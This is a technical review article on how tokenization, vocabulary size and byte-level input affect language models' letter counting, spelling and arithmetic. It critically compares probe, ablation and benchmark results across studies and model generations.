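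Yet in most layers, a probe at the last token of the word recovered the correct letter count more than 80% of the time. It could do so even when the model's answer was wrong. The team then converted each layer's internal state into answer probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In the last layers, the probability of the correct count fell relative to that of the answer the model eventually gave. In Qwen2.5 3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30%. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

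A probe can recover a letter count that the model has never computed. Long words are more likely to contain a letter several times, so a probe can predict the count fairly well from word length. Datta and colleagues trained and tested their probes on different words, which rules out memorised answers but not this kind of shortcut.

Acharya and colleagues measured how much such shortcuts matter. In their first counting test, word length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always choosing the most common answer. Probes beat the best shortcut in only 2 of 16 models. The team then chose words for which length, repeated letters and the choice of letter were almost useless for predicting the answer. On these words, probes beat the best remaining shortcut in 14 models, but even the most accurate probe was right only about two-thirds of the time.

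The models therefore had some information about letter counts, though probably much less than a complete answer. The 80% figure that Datta and colleagues report is not directly comparable, because it comes from different words and a separate probe for each letter. But if the count is only weakly present, a final layer that defaults to "1" would look much like one that suppresses a correct answer.

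*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) provides better evidence that late layers can cause a wrong count. Five small models had to count how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten words. Every word was a single token, so tokenization did not obscure the items being counted. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, and the 3B version answered 14. In the three models that failed, Venkatesh traced the wrong number to specific blocks in late layers, and switching off the main block changed the answer. Two of these three models counted correctly when commas separated the words.

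Switching off a block tests cause and effect, which a probe can't do. The probes in this study are less convincing. They recovered the count almost perfectly, but each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so they may have measured the prompt's length instead.

Late layers may also be where larger models improve. Acharya and colleagues found that information about a word's letters at the word's own tokens did not grow reliably between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. At the position where the model gives its answer, information about the last and most frequent letters grew with size, but only in later layers and only when the prompt asked for it. The researchers could not tell whether larger models computed more there or only put the same information into a form that probes could read more easily.

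### Adding the letters back

Rabe and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether hidden letters cause errors. They kept GPT-4's tokenizer and added each token's spelling to its embedding. For a token *t* with bytes *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, the new embedding is

$$e_{\text{bee}}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}}(t) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \text{RoPE}(e_{b_i}, i)\right)$$

The first term is the usual embedding. The sum adds a learned vector for each of the token's first 16 bytes. RoPE rotates each vector by an amount that depends on the byte's position, so "tab" and "bat" get different sums. The constant *α* keeps the embedding and the sum at a similar size.

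The team trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same data in the same order, one with the added spelling and one without. Both then answered spelling questions after seeing three worked examples.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% | +14.8 points |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% | +5.9 points |
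| Reverse a word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

Rabe and colleagues write the first gain as "+14.8%", but it is 14.8 percentage points. The score more than doubled, a relative increase of 117%. With 2,450 counting questions, a gap that large cannot be due to chance in the choice of words.

The result is strong evidence that missing letter information causes some counting errors, since the tokenizer, data and network were otherwise the same. It also indicates that tokenization matters, at least for small models. But the improved model still got nearly three out of four counting questions wrong, so giving it the letters solved only part of the problem.

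Reversal did not improve at all. Both models wrote words forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversal requires a procedure that the letters alone do not provide. With only 100 reversal questions, the test could have missed an improvement of a point or two, but not one as large as the gain in counting.

The team ran these spelling tests only on its largest models, which are small by current standards. A model such as Llama 3 8B, which can already spell 94% of its tokens, has less to gain from added spelling. Its remaining errors probably come more from how it uses the letters than from getting them wrong.

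## Do vocabulary size and byte-level input change character-task scores?

Both can change the scores, but byte-level input has the larger measured effect. Small models learn to work with letters somewhat later when their vocabulary is larger. Byte-level models trained on letter tasks can score close to 100% on tasks that subword models of the same size mostly fail. Without that training, byte-level models have often done no better than subword models.

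### Longer and rarer tokens

A larger vocabulary comes from more BPE merges, so its tokens tend to be longer. Suppose a tokenizer that splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" gains an entry for the whole word. The model now has to learn ten letters from one vector, when previously the longest piece had five. It also gets fewer examples of "berry", because that token no longer appears in "strawberry".

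Longer tokens do seem to hide letters, as the results of both Uzan and Pinter and Sato and Sasano suggest.

Most common English words already have their own token, so a larger vocabulary has a limited effect on how they are split. Altıntaş and colleagues counted between 1.14 and 1.75 tokens per English word for 13 subword tokenizers with vocabularies of 32,000 to about 256,000 entries. They counted 4.40 for ByT5, a byte-level tokenizer.

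### When letter skills appear

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) measured how vocabulary size affects learning in an artificial language. Its words were random strings of letters, all the same length and equally common, and each word was one token. The sentences had no grammar or meaning. This let the team change the vocabulary size without changing anything else about the text.

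The models learned 19 tasks. Seven involved whole words, such as reversing the order of words. The other twelve involved letters, such as removing every "r" from a sentence or capitalising every third letter. A word that lost a letter no longer matched any token, so the models had to write the rest of it letter by letter. They could learn which letters a token contained only from examples like these.

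Cosma and colleagues used vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 words and word lengths of four, six and eight letters. For each run, they recorded the training step at which accuracy first passed 0.5%. This very low threshold marks the first sign of a skill rather than mastery, but accuracy on these tasks tended to rise suddenly once it began to improve.

Larger vocabularies and longer words both delayed the letter skills. The learning curves for different settings lined up when the team rescaled the training steps by the square root of the vocabulary size |*V*| times the word length *K*:

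$$\text{step at which the skill appears} \propto \sqrt{|V| \cdot K}$$

The formula comes from percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly becomes connected as links are added. Here, each link joins a token to one of its letters. The model learns the links gradually, and the skill appears once it has learned enough of them. A larger vocabulary or longer words mean more links to learn.

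The team also trained larger models, and models with a small extra module that gave each token access to its own letters. The table shows when letter skills appeared with four-letter words:

| Model size | Ordinary, 8,192 words | Ordinary, 16,384 words | With letters, 8,192 words | With letters, 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | after step 750,000, if at all | after step 750,000, if at all | 77,000 | 110,000 |
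| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |

Doubling the vocabulary delayed the skills by 44% in the middle-sized ordinary model and by 36% in the largest. The formula predicts 41%. Enlarging the model from 45 to 150 million parameters more than made up for that delay.

Giving models access to letters helped much more than shrinking their vocabulary. The smallest model with the letter module learned slightly sooner than an ordinary model with about 15 times as many parameters. Cosma and colleagues say the module removes the effect of vocabulary size, but the table only partly supports this, since models with the larger vocabulary still took longer to learn at two of the three model sizes.

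The ordinary model did worse on real text. When trained on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, it did not learn the letter tasks at any point in the run, but the version with the letter module did. These models had about 10 million parameters, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 or Llama 2 themselves could not learn such tasks.

If the square-root rule held for commercial models, OpenAI's move from 100,000 to 200,000 vocabulary entries would have delayed letter skills by about 41%, and slightly more because the tokens are longer. A developer could offset that delay with more training or a larger model, which may be why Llama 3 8B, with 128,000 entries, spelled far more of its tokens correctly than Amber 6.7B did with 32,000. The rule gives reason to expect that a larger vocabulary slows learning when everything else stays the same, but that is rarely the case between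 two model generations.

### Fourteen tokenizers and damaged text

The 14 TokSuite models let us compare tokenizers that developers use. Each model has about a billion non-embedding parameters, and tokens shared by several vocabularies started with the same vectors. Altıntaş and colleagues asked the models simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, such as what the capital of France is.

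Most of the models could answer the original questions. The researchers then altered the text with typos, missing accents, unusual Unicode characters or other changes that people make in practice, and measured the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy on original text} - \text{accuracy on altered text}}{\text{accuracy on original text}}$$

A drop of 0.25 means the model lost a quarter of its original score. The table gives results for nine of the tokenizers, ordered by vocabulary size. The last column covers spelling and grammar errors in English.

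| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Average drop | Drop with English errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

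Vocabulary size explains little of the variation in these drops. In the full set of 14, the average drop is 0.22 for the five smallest vocabularies and 0.24 for the five largest, and most of that difference comes from TokenMonster. Phi-3 has almost the same number of entries as TokenMonster but a much larger drop.

Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster did well because it splits the same word more consistently, for example by treating "hello" the same with or without a space before it. However, TokenMonster's model also scored lower on the original questions, which makes its drop look a little better than it is. Guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right, so a model with a lower starting score has less room to fall.

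The byte-level model, ByT5, had the smallest drop in score on text with English errors. A typo changes one or two of its tokens, while a subword tokenizer may split the whole word differently. But ByT5 had no such advantage on spaced-out or hyphenated text. Spacing lowered its score by 0.69 and hyphenation by 0.67, compared with average drops of 0.64 and 0.67 across all 14 models. Byte-level input doesn't help much with text in a form that was rare in the model's training data.

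Model size had a small effect on the average drop. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 at 7 billion. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than scale for this kind of robustness.

That conclusion is too strong for most of the tokenizers. When the team trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from three random seeds, its average drop ranged from 0.24 to 0.27. Most of the tokenizers fall within or close to that range, so their order could easily change in another run. TokenMonster's lead is too large to be explained by this variation. Increasing model size also clearly reduced the drop for some kinds of damage. On noisy non-English text, it fell from 0.24 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.14 in the largest.

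The models were also trained on different amounts of text, because each had the same token budget. When the researchers retrained four of them on equal amounts of text, the average drops were between 0.23 and 0.25. The main finding therefore held, but Comma lost its lead over the other three.

ByT5 was not one of the four, although it had the greatest disadvantage. Its model did about as well as the others after training on less than a quarter as much text as most of them. The unequal amounts of training text therefore can't explain its good results, and may make its advantage look smaller than it is.

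TokSuite measures robustness more than spelling, since a model can recognise a misspelled question without being able to name any of its letters. It includes 20 elementary arithmetic questions, but Altıntaş and colleagues left out harder mathematics and code because models of this size gave inconsistent results. A developer can't use it to predict how a new tokenizer will affect word reversal or long multiplication.

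### Bytes and subwords at five sizes

To test letter skills directly, Wang and colleagues trained byte-level and subword models at five sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned both kinds on a mixture that included tasks like those in CUTE, the benchmark that pairs letter tasks with word tasks, so the subword models had the same kind of training on these tasks as the byte-level models.

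| Model size | Subword | Byte-level |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 69.89% | 99.19% |
| 400 million | 70.78% | 99.18% |
| 700 million | 73.04% | 99.52% |
| 1 billion | 76.44% | 99.56% |
| 3 billion | 80.83% | 99.93% |

The smallest byte-level model beat the largest subword model by 18 points. The averages understate the difference on letter tasks, because CUTE also includes tasks with whole words and random strings, which subword models handle well. The next table separates the task types for the 3-billion-parameter models.

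| Task | Subword, letters in real words | Subword, letters in random strings | Subword, words in sentences | Byte-level, letters in real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | 31.5% | 95.1% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Delete | 41.1% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Substitute | 32.0% | 94.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Swap | 18.0% | 89.5% | 98.8% | 100% |

The gap between the subword and byte-level models is largest on letter swapping. At 200 million parameters, the subword model swapped letters correctly in 4.0% of real words, and the byte-level model did so in 99.5%. A subword model with fifteen times as many parameters scored 18.0%.

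A random string such as "bdj" is unlikely to have its own token, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, often single letters. The 3-billion-parameter subword model swapped letters in 89.5% of these strings, so it had learned how to swap. It failed on ordinary words because their letters were inside longer tokens.

Wang and colleagues' models were trained on tasks of this kind, so their results are better evidence than Xu and Ma's test of splitting words into letters.

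Poor spelling can't explain all of the failures either. The same subword model spelled 81.8% of real words correctly. Spelling a word and then swapping its letters as reliably as in random strings would give about 73% accuracy on the swaps (0.818 × 0.895), but the model scored 18.0%. The prompt asked for only the final answer, so the model could not write out the letters first.

Byte-level output probably contributes to the advantage too. Wang and colleagues connected their models to an image encoder and tested them on OCRBench, a benchmark for reading text in pictures. The text in the picture never passes through a tokenizer, so tokenization can't obscure its letters. The 3-billion-parameter byte-level model still scored 42.4%, compared with 34.7% for the subword model. Writing one letter at a time may have helped, although the byte-level models were also slightly better at ordinary language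 tasks.

### The price of reading every letter

The byte-level models in this comparison had two advantages besides their input. For the first 30% of training, they read bytes in averaged groups of four, which by the paper's formula lets a model read 1.9 times as much text for the same number of training tokens. Wang and colleagues appear to leave out this effect when they describe the two families as reading about the same amount. The byte-level models also received extra vectors for strings of five to eight bytes.

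The byte-level models also needed more computation for the same text, and at equal training computation the subword models predicted text better. Wang and colleagues closed most of the gap to byte-level models of equal size by running a subword network four times per token. Much of the byte-level models' lead in general prediction therefore seems to come from extra computation.

Extra pretraining computation does not explain the byte-level model's lead on letter tasks. Based on the training settings and formulas in the paper, the 3-billion-parameter subword model used roughly six times as much pretraining computation as the 200-million-parameter byte-level model, yet it scored 18 points lower on CUTE.

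Writing one byte per forward pass is slow, but developers can speed this up with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. In a simulation with 200-million-parameter draft models, the large model accepted about 9.5 bytes per pass in both families. Byte-level text is easy to draft because many letters are almost certain once a word has begun.

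A model may not need to keep every letter separate throughout the network. Wang and colleagues ran seven of the 28 layers in their 1-billion-parameter byte-level model on averaged groups of about four bytes, without retraining it. When they did this in layers 21 to 27, the model's scores on CUTE and several other tests stayed close to normal. The same change badly damaged the subword model's performance. This supports designs that read and write bytes but do most of their computation on groups of bytes, called patches.

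### Separating the training data from the bytes

Bolmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of these patch designs. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (*Bolmo*, 2025) built it by converting Olmo 3 7B, an existing subword model, instead of training from scratch. They also gave the original model the same further training, so readers can separate the effect of new data from the effect of byte-level input.

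Bolmo reads bytes through a small network that groups them into patches. The main network, taken from Olmo 3, processes the patches, and another small network writes the output byte by byte. The conversion had two stages:

1. The small networks learned to imitate Olmo 3 while the main network stayed frozen. The patches came to match the old token boundaries at more than 99% of positions.
2. The whole model trained on 39.3 billion tokens of text, so the main network could learn to use the letters.

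The training data included CUTE-style exercises that did not overlap with the test questions. These made up about 0.04% of the data, or about 17 million tokens in the second stage. The control model was Olmo 3 with its old tokenizer and the same 39.3 billion tokens of further training.

| Model | CUTE score |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 56.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B after further training | 72.9 |
| Bolmo 7B | 78.6 |

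Bolmo scores 21.7 points higher than Olmo 3. Further training alone raised the subword model's score by 16.0 points, so the conversion to bytes accounts for the other 5.7, or about a quarter of the gain. Attributing the whole difference between Olmo 3 and Bolmo to bytes would overstate their measured effect almost fourfold.

This split depends on the order of the steps. Minixhofer and colleagues did not report a version of Bolmo trained without the letter exercises, so we can't tell what bytes would have added on their own. The exercises may also work better with bytes, since a model can learn more from a spelling exercise when it receives the individual letters as input.

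Results from the smaller Bolmo model suggest that byte-level input improves character-task scores, but makes almost no difference until the main network has trained with it. OLMo 2 1B, the model it was converted from, scored 27.5 on CUTE. After the first stage of conversion, the model could read and write bytes but scored only 28.8. After the second stage, which trained the main network, it scored 60.0. There was no control for further training at this size, so some of the later gain may come from the additional training data.

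Byte-level input made a much smaller difference in Bolmo than in Wang and colleagues' models. Bolmo's main network had learned from subwords and still works on patches about as long as the old tokens. Its designers also kept the old token vectors and added them to the byte vectors. Wang and colleagues trained every layer on bytes from the start, then fine-tuned the models on letter tasks. Bolmo probably better indicates what a developer would gain by converting an existing model, while Wang and colleagues' experiment shows what is possible with a new one.

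Mathematics scores also fell after the conversion. Bolmo 7B scored 68.0 on the school problems in GSM8K, down from 73.1 for Olmo 3, and 29.8 on the harder MATH benchmark, down from 37.5. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of Bolmo's general losses to the further training rather than to bytes, because the control model's scores usually fell too.

### Byte-level models that still fail

Several byte-level models did no better on CUTE than subword models of similar size. Minixhofer and colleagues tested these alongside Bolmo:

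| Model | Type | CUTE score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Subword | 56.9 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | Byte-level | 54.2 |
| BLT 7B | Byte-level | 52.3 |
| EvaByte 6.5B | Byte-level | 50.8 |
| BLT 1B | Byte-level | 37.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Subword | 27.5 |
| H-Net XL, two stages | Byte-level | 24.2 |
| H-Net XL, one stage | Byte-level | 17.4 |

H-Net (Hwang, Wang and Gu, ICLR 2026) learns where to group bytes into patches. The two-stage version, which groups them twice, did better than the one-stage version. But it also had more parameters (1.60 billion compared with 1.27 billion), so the extra grouping may not be the reason.

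Some of the tasks should be easy for a model that receives every letter, so a low score is surprising. To spell a word, for example, the model only has to copy the letters and put spaces between them. H-Net also scored lower than OLMo 2 on a broad set of language tests, so it may often have failed to work out from the examples what the task was. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models. Olmo 3 probably trained on far more text, which may have made up for receiving tokens instead of individual letters.

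BLT 1B is the exception in the table, scoring ten points above OLMo 2 1B. But it has 4.53 billion parameters including its large embedding tables, about three times as many as OLMo 2 1B, so the higher score can't be attributed to byte-level input alone.

Byte-level models can also be poor at predicting individual characters. Wang and colleagues found that H-Net made its worst predictions on tabs, line breaks and curly brackets. They suspect the cause is the filters on its training data, which removed whole documents containing an opening curly bracket. H-Net has a token for each of these characters but may have seen some of them very rarely during training.

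Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models and used a slightly different scoring method, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in this table. Still, their 200-million-parameter model scored 99.19% after training on letter tasks, while byte-level models more than 30 times larger scored about 50 in the table. Byte-level input seems to make letter skills much easier to learn, but a model still needs training that teaches those skills.

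### Splitting tokens at random

Developers can also give a model more information about spelling without giving up subwords. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) does this by varying how the tokenizer splits the training text. The model might receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry" in one sentence, and as "str", "aw", "ber" and "ry" in another. Because the different versions appear in similar contexts, the model can learn that "berry" is the same text as "ber" followed by "ry".

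An earlier version of *StochasTok* reports that randomly splitting tokens during pretraining greatly changes a model's internal representations and lets it learn details of spelling while keeping what it learns from ordinary tokens. In terms of the artificial-language experiment, each new split gives the model another chance to link a token to its letters.

A commenter in the online discussion *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* doubts that this is enough for letter tasks. The commenter expects BPE dropout, a related method that randomly skips merges, to help models learn more about their tokens, but points out that the models still can't access individual letters directly.

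Wang and colleagues' results support this objection. Their largest subword model could spell most of the real words in the test but could rarely swap letters in them, so better knowledge of spelling may not be enough for such tasks. Random splitting should help more with spelling a word out than with changing its letters in a single short answer.

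## Can a tokenizer switch put a larger model below its predecessor?

A tokenizer switch can in principle make a larger model score below its predecessor, and the tokenizer effects researchers have measured are large enough to do this on narrow tests. Released models provide no example that isolates this effect, because developers change the training data and much else along with the tokenizer.

### The crossing condition

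Suppose a developer replaces tokenizer A with tokenizer B and also makes the model larger and trains it better. Three scores on the same task matter:

- *S*(A, old) is the predecessor's score.
- *S*(B, new) is the successor's score.
- *S*(A, new) is the score the successor would have reached with the old tokenizer.

The gain from size and training is *G* = *S*(A, new) − *S*(A, old), and the loss from the switch is *E* = *S*(A, new) − *S*(B, new). Subtracting one from the other gives

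$$S(B, \text{new}) - S(A, \text{old}) = G - E$$

so the successor scores lower whenever *E* > *G*.

For a commercial model, outsiders can't measure *S*(A, new), because the developer doesn't release a version of the new model with the old tokenizer. The matched byte-level and subword models of Wang and colleagues supply all three scores for CUTE. With the 200-million-parameter byte-level model as the predecessor and the 3-billion-parameter subword model as the successor, the figures are

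$$G = 99.93 - 99.19 = 0.74, \qquad E = 99.93 - 80.83 = 19.10$$

A line of models that switched from bytes to subwords while growing fifteenfold would therefore lose about 18.4 points on CUTE. This example is hypothetical. Nobody released these models as two generations, and developers who experiment with bytes usually switch from subwords to bytes.

The drop is so large partly because the predecessor scored 99.19%, which left even a perfect successor only 0.81 points to gain. A tokenizer switch is most likely to show up as a drop on a test where the old model already scored close to 100%.

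The size of the tokenizer effect also depends on the model size at which we measure it. If the developer had switched tokenizers at 200 million parameters and then enlarged the model, the switch would have lowered the score by 29.3 points instead of about 19, and the enlargement would have raised it by 10.9. The net change would be the same. *E* in the formula is the effect at the successor's size, so an estimate from a smaller model can overstate it.

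The subword models gained about 2.8 points on average each time their size doubled. At that rate, a subword model would need nearly 300 billion parameters to match the smallest byte-level model. That estimate is an extrapolation to a hundred times the largest size tested, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

The effect was much smaller in other experiments. When Olmo 3 was converted to the byte-level model Bolmo, the switch to bytes accounted for 5.7 points on CUTE, while further training alone added 16.0 points to the subword model. At these sizes, ordinary progress between two generations would completely hide the effect of the switch.

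### From single digits to groups of three

Meta switched from single-digit to three-digit tokens between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Among the small models that Kreitner and colleagues trained, those with three-digit tokens scored 3.6 points lower than those with single-digit tokens on addition and subtraction, and 49.4 points lower on multiplication.

A successor could easily make up 3.6 points but not 49.4, because the single-digit model already scored 78.4% on multiplication and had only 21.6 points left to gain. With a tokenizer effect *E* of 49.4 points, a larger successor would avoid a drop only if its size or training also shrank *E*.

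The evidence on whether a larger model size makes up for a less suitable tokenizer is mixed. Zhou and colleagues trained models from scratch and found that the data-efficiency advantage of single-digit tokens did not shrink with model size. In *Number Cookbook*, two-digit tokens caught up with single-digit tokens at 3 billion parameters, but three-digit tokens remained behind. The 3-billion-parameter models also trained on sums of up to 40 digits, while the smaller ones trained on sums of up to 8, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

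Both experiments used models that had seen nothing but arithmetic. Large models trained on ordinary text look different, at least on easy problems. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues report accuracy on simple sums for four such models:

| Model | Number tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Up to three digits | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | Up to three digits | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Up to three digits | 99% |
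| Gemma 2 9B | Single digits | 98.5% |

This kind of test could not detect a switch in either direction. Size alone did not remove the gap in the from-scratch experiments, so the amount and variety of training probably matter more than the parameter count.

*G*, the other half of the condition, also varies widely with the test's difficulty. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a personal project page, gives addition scores, each based on 200 problems, for five sizes of Qwen2.5. All five split numbers into single digits.

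| Model size | 5-digit sums | 8-digit sums | 12-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45% | 4% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 84% | 64% | 30% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 77% | 36% |
| 7 billion | 94% | 84% | 43% |
| 14 billion | 98% | 93% | 76% |

If a tokenizer switch lowered scores by 10 points, a 14-billion-parameter successor would fall below its 7-billion-parameter predecessor on five-digit sums, where doubling the size gained only 4 points. On twelve-digit sums, the same doubling gained 33 points, so the successor would still be well ahead. Two evaluators testing the same two models on different number lengths could therefore disagree about whether the new one was worse.

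### Real models on either side of a switch

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are the best-documented pair. *Number Cookbook* tests Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which splits digits into tokens the same way as Llama 3. The models had to give the sum without tools or written reasoning. The table also includes Qwen2 7B, a model of similar size from Llama 3's generation.

| Digits in the longer number | Llama 2 7B (single digits) | Llama 3.1 8B (groups of three) | Qwen2 7B (single digits) |
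|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 74% | 95% | 93% |
| 5–8 | 11% | 38% | 70% |
| 9–14 | 0% | 6% | 23% |
| 15–20 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

The successor did better at every length, even though it had switched to the grouping that does worse in controlled experiments. *G* was therefore larger than *E*, but the scores don't show how large either was.

Qwen2's lead on sums of five to eight digits, which widened to 82% against 41% with five worked examples, could mean that Llama 3.1 would have improved even more if its tokenizer had split numbers into single digits. But Alibaba also trained Qwen2 on different data. GPT-4o reached about 80% at these lengths with three-digit groups, so the grouping clearly doesn't limit accuracy to 38%.

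*Number Cookbook* also reports an experiment that changed the number tokens of Llama 3.1 8B and then fine-tuned it on number tasks. None of the altered versions did better than the original model or one fine-tuned with its usual tokens, and the changes often lowered performance substantially. They probably disrupted what the model had already learned, so the result is weak evidence about a successor trained with its new tokenizer from the start.

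Anthropic also changed the tokenizer between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It reported better results for Opus 4.7 across a range of benchmarks, but its announcement gives no arithmetic or spelling scores. The announcement does list other changes that could affect such scores. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally, so prompts written for earlier models can produce unexpected results, and it reasons for longer at the higher effort settings. Either change might alter the result of a spelling test with a loosely worded prompt.

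None of these pairs isolates the tokenizer. Published comparisons of unrelated models help little, because researchers rarely report how the models split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they evaluated tokenize numbers, while 83 compared models with different digit rules without pointing this out. The exact shares may be off because the researchers selected papers by title keywords and judged them by hand, but the pattern is clear.

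### GPT-4 Turbo declined without a switch

The clearest decline linked to digit grouping happened between two models with the same tokenizer. After their main tests on GPT-3.5, Singh and Strouse gave the same 90 addition problems, with and without commas, to later and larger OpenAI models.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 did better than the March version, and the gap between the two formats became much smaller. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released as a preview in November 2023, did slightly worse overall than the June version, and the gap widened again.

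With only 90 problems, a slight overall decline could be chance. The gap's return is more convincing because it also appeared in the larger set of problems with controlled answer lengths. Without commas, most of the points GPT-4 Turbo lost were on sums whose answer was longer than both addends, the same kind of sum that GPT-3.5 failed on.

Singh and Strouse assume that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, and that OpenAI may have trained it to imitate GPT-4. They think a larger model with more training can learn to overcome an awkward grouping of digits, but loses some of that ability when the developer scales it down. OpenAI has not published either model's size, so this is a guess.

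Their own results suggest that size may not be the only factor. Between March and June, GPT-4 became much less sensitive to digit grouping, presumably without becoming larger, while the June update to GPT-3.5 brought no such improvement. Changes in training can evidently alter this sensitivity too, and OpenAI could have reversed some of those changes in GPT-4 Turbo.

In the crossing condition, *E* is zero for this pair because the tokenizer stayed the same, and *G* is negative. The loss still came partly through the tokenizer, since the new model performed worse with the old token boundaries. Evaluators therefore can't rule out a tokenizer effect just because two models share a tokenizer. A newer model is also not always larger, particularly when the developer sells it as faster or cheaper.

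### The same digit rule with very different scores

Training can also produce much larger differences than any tokenizer experiment. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff* compares two models that both split numbers into single digits and had training to follow instructions:

| Model | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 98% | 90% | 76% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 65% | 48% | 0% | 0% |

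SmolLM2 has more than three times as many parameters as the other model, yet it solved none of the three-digit sums. If the same company had released the two models as successive generations, an observer might well have suspected that the tokenizer caused the failure.

The project page attributes the gap to arithmetic training in Qwen2.5. This is plausible, but its tests compare finished models and do not vary the training. SmolLM2's 65% on one-digit sums suggests that it may also have had trouble with the prompt or the answer format. The page also contains errors, such as listing Llama 3 among the models that split numbers into single digits. Its scores show that models with the same digit rule can perform differently, but not how much each part of the training contributed.

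### Direct answers expose the effect

Tokenizer effects are easiest to see when a model has to answer immediately, because the model can't first spell out the word or regroup the number's digits.

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, January 2026) measured how much this helps on practical tasks. The benchmark has 1,700 problems across ten tasks that require close attention to characters but little other reasoning. They include decoding ciphers, masking parts of phone numbers, and reading the board in Gomoku, a game where players try to get five stones in a row. The table compares models that answer more or less directly with reasoning models from the same developers. The last row gives an F1 score, which combines the share of real differences a model found with the share of its reported differences that were real.

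| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a text as keystrokes | 86% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Reconstruct a text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77% | 85% | 32% | 97% |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |
| Read diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% |
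| Find differences between two character grids | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so the tokenizer cannot explain the difference between them. R1's written reasoning shows it splitting tokens into characters before working on them. This takes many more tokens. R1 averaged 12,665 tokens when comparing two character grids, while V3 averaged 1,331. On the keystroke tasks, R1 wrote about 100 times as many tokens as V3.

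OpenAI doubled the size of its tokenizer's vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 did better on almost everything, but when the models had to lay out data as an aligned table, it filled in only 66% of the cells correctly, compared with 95% for GPT-4. The larger vocabulary might have contributed, for example through tokens that merge spaces with the contents of a cell. But GPT-5 aligned more of its tables correctly than GPT-4, and OpenAI changed nearly everything else about the model too, so there is no good reason to single out the tokenizer.

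The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate in OpenAI's o4-mini, because users can change how much the same model reasons. Each cell gives the score and the average number of tokens the model wrote.

| Task | Low reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Read diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 42% (2,310 tokens) | 97% (15,259 tokens) |
| Restore text with disguised letters | 20% (619 tokens) | 47% (3,325 tokens) |
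| Encode and decode ciphers | 14% (3,404 tokens) | 38% (24,118 tokens) |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 86% (1,447 tokens) | 98% (3,768 tokens) |
| Mask private numbers | 86% (895 tokens) | 88% (3,563 tokens) |

Changing one setting moved the Gomoku score by 55 points. Lowering the default amount of reasoning in a new model could reduce its score on such a task more than most tokenizer switches would.

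Hou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to tokenization, but their benchmark never changes the token boundaries alone. Reasoning also helps with tracking positions and carrying out long sequences of small steps, which would be hard for a model that answers directly, whatever its tokenizer. In the keystroke task, for example, the input probably lists many letters separately, so GPT-4's score of 0% may have more to do with the number of steps than with letters hidden inside tokens.

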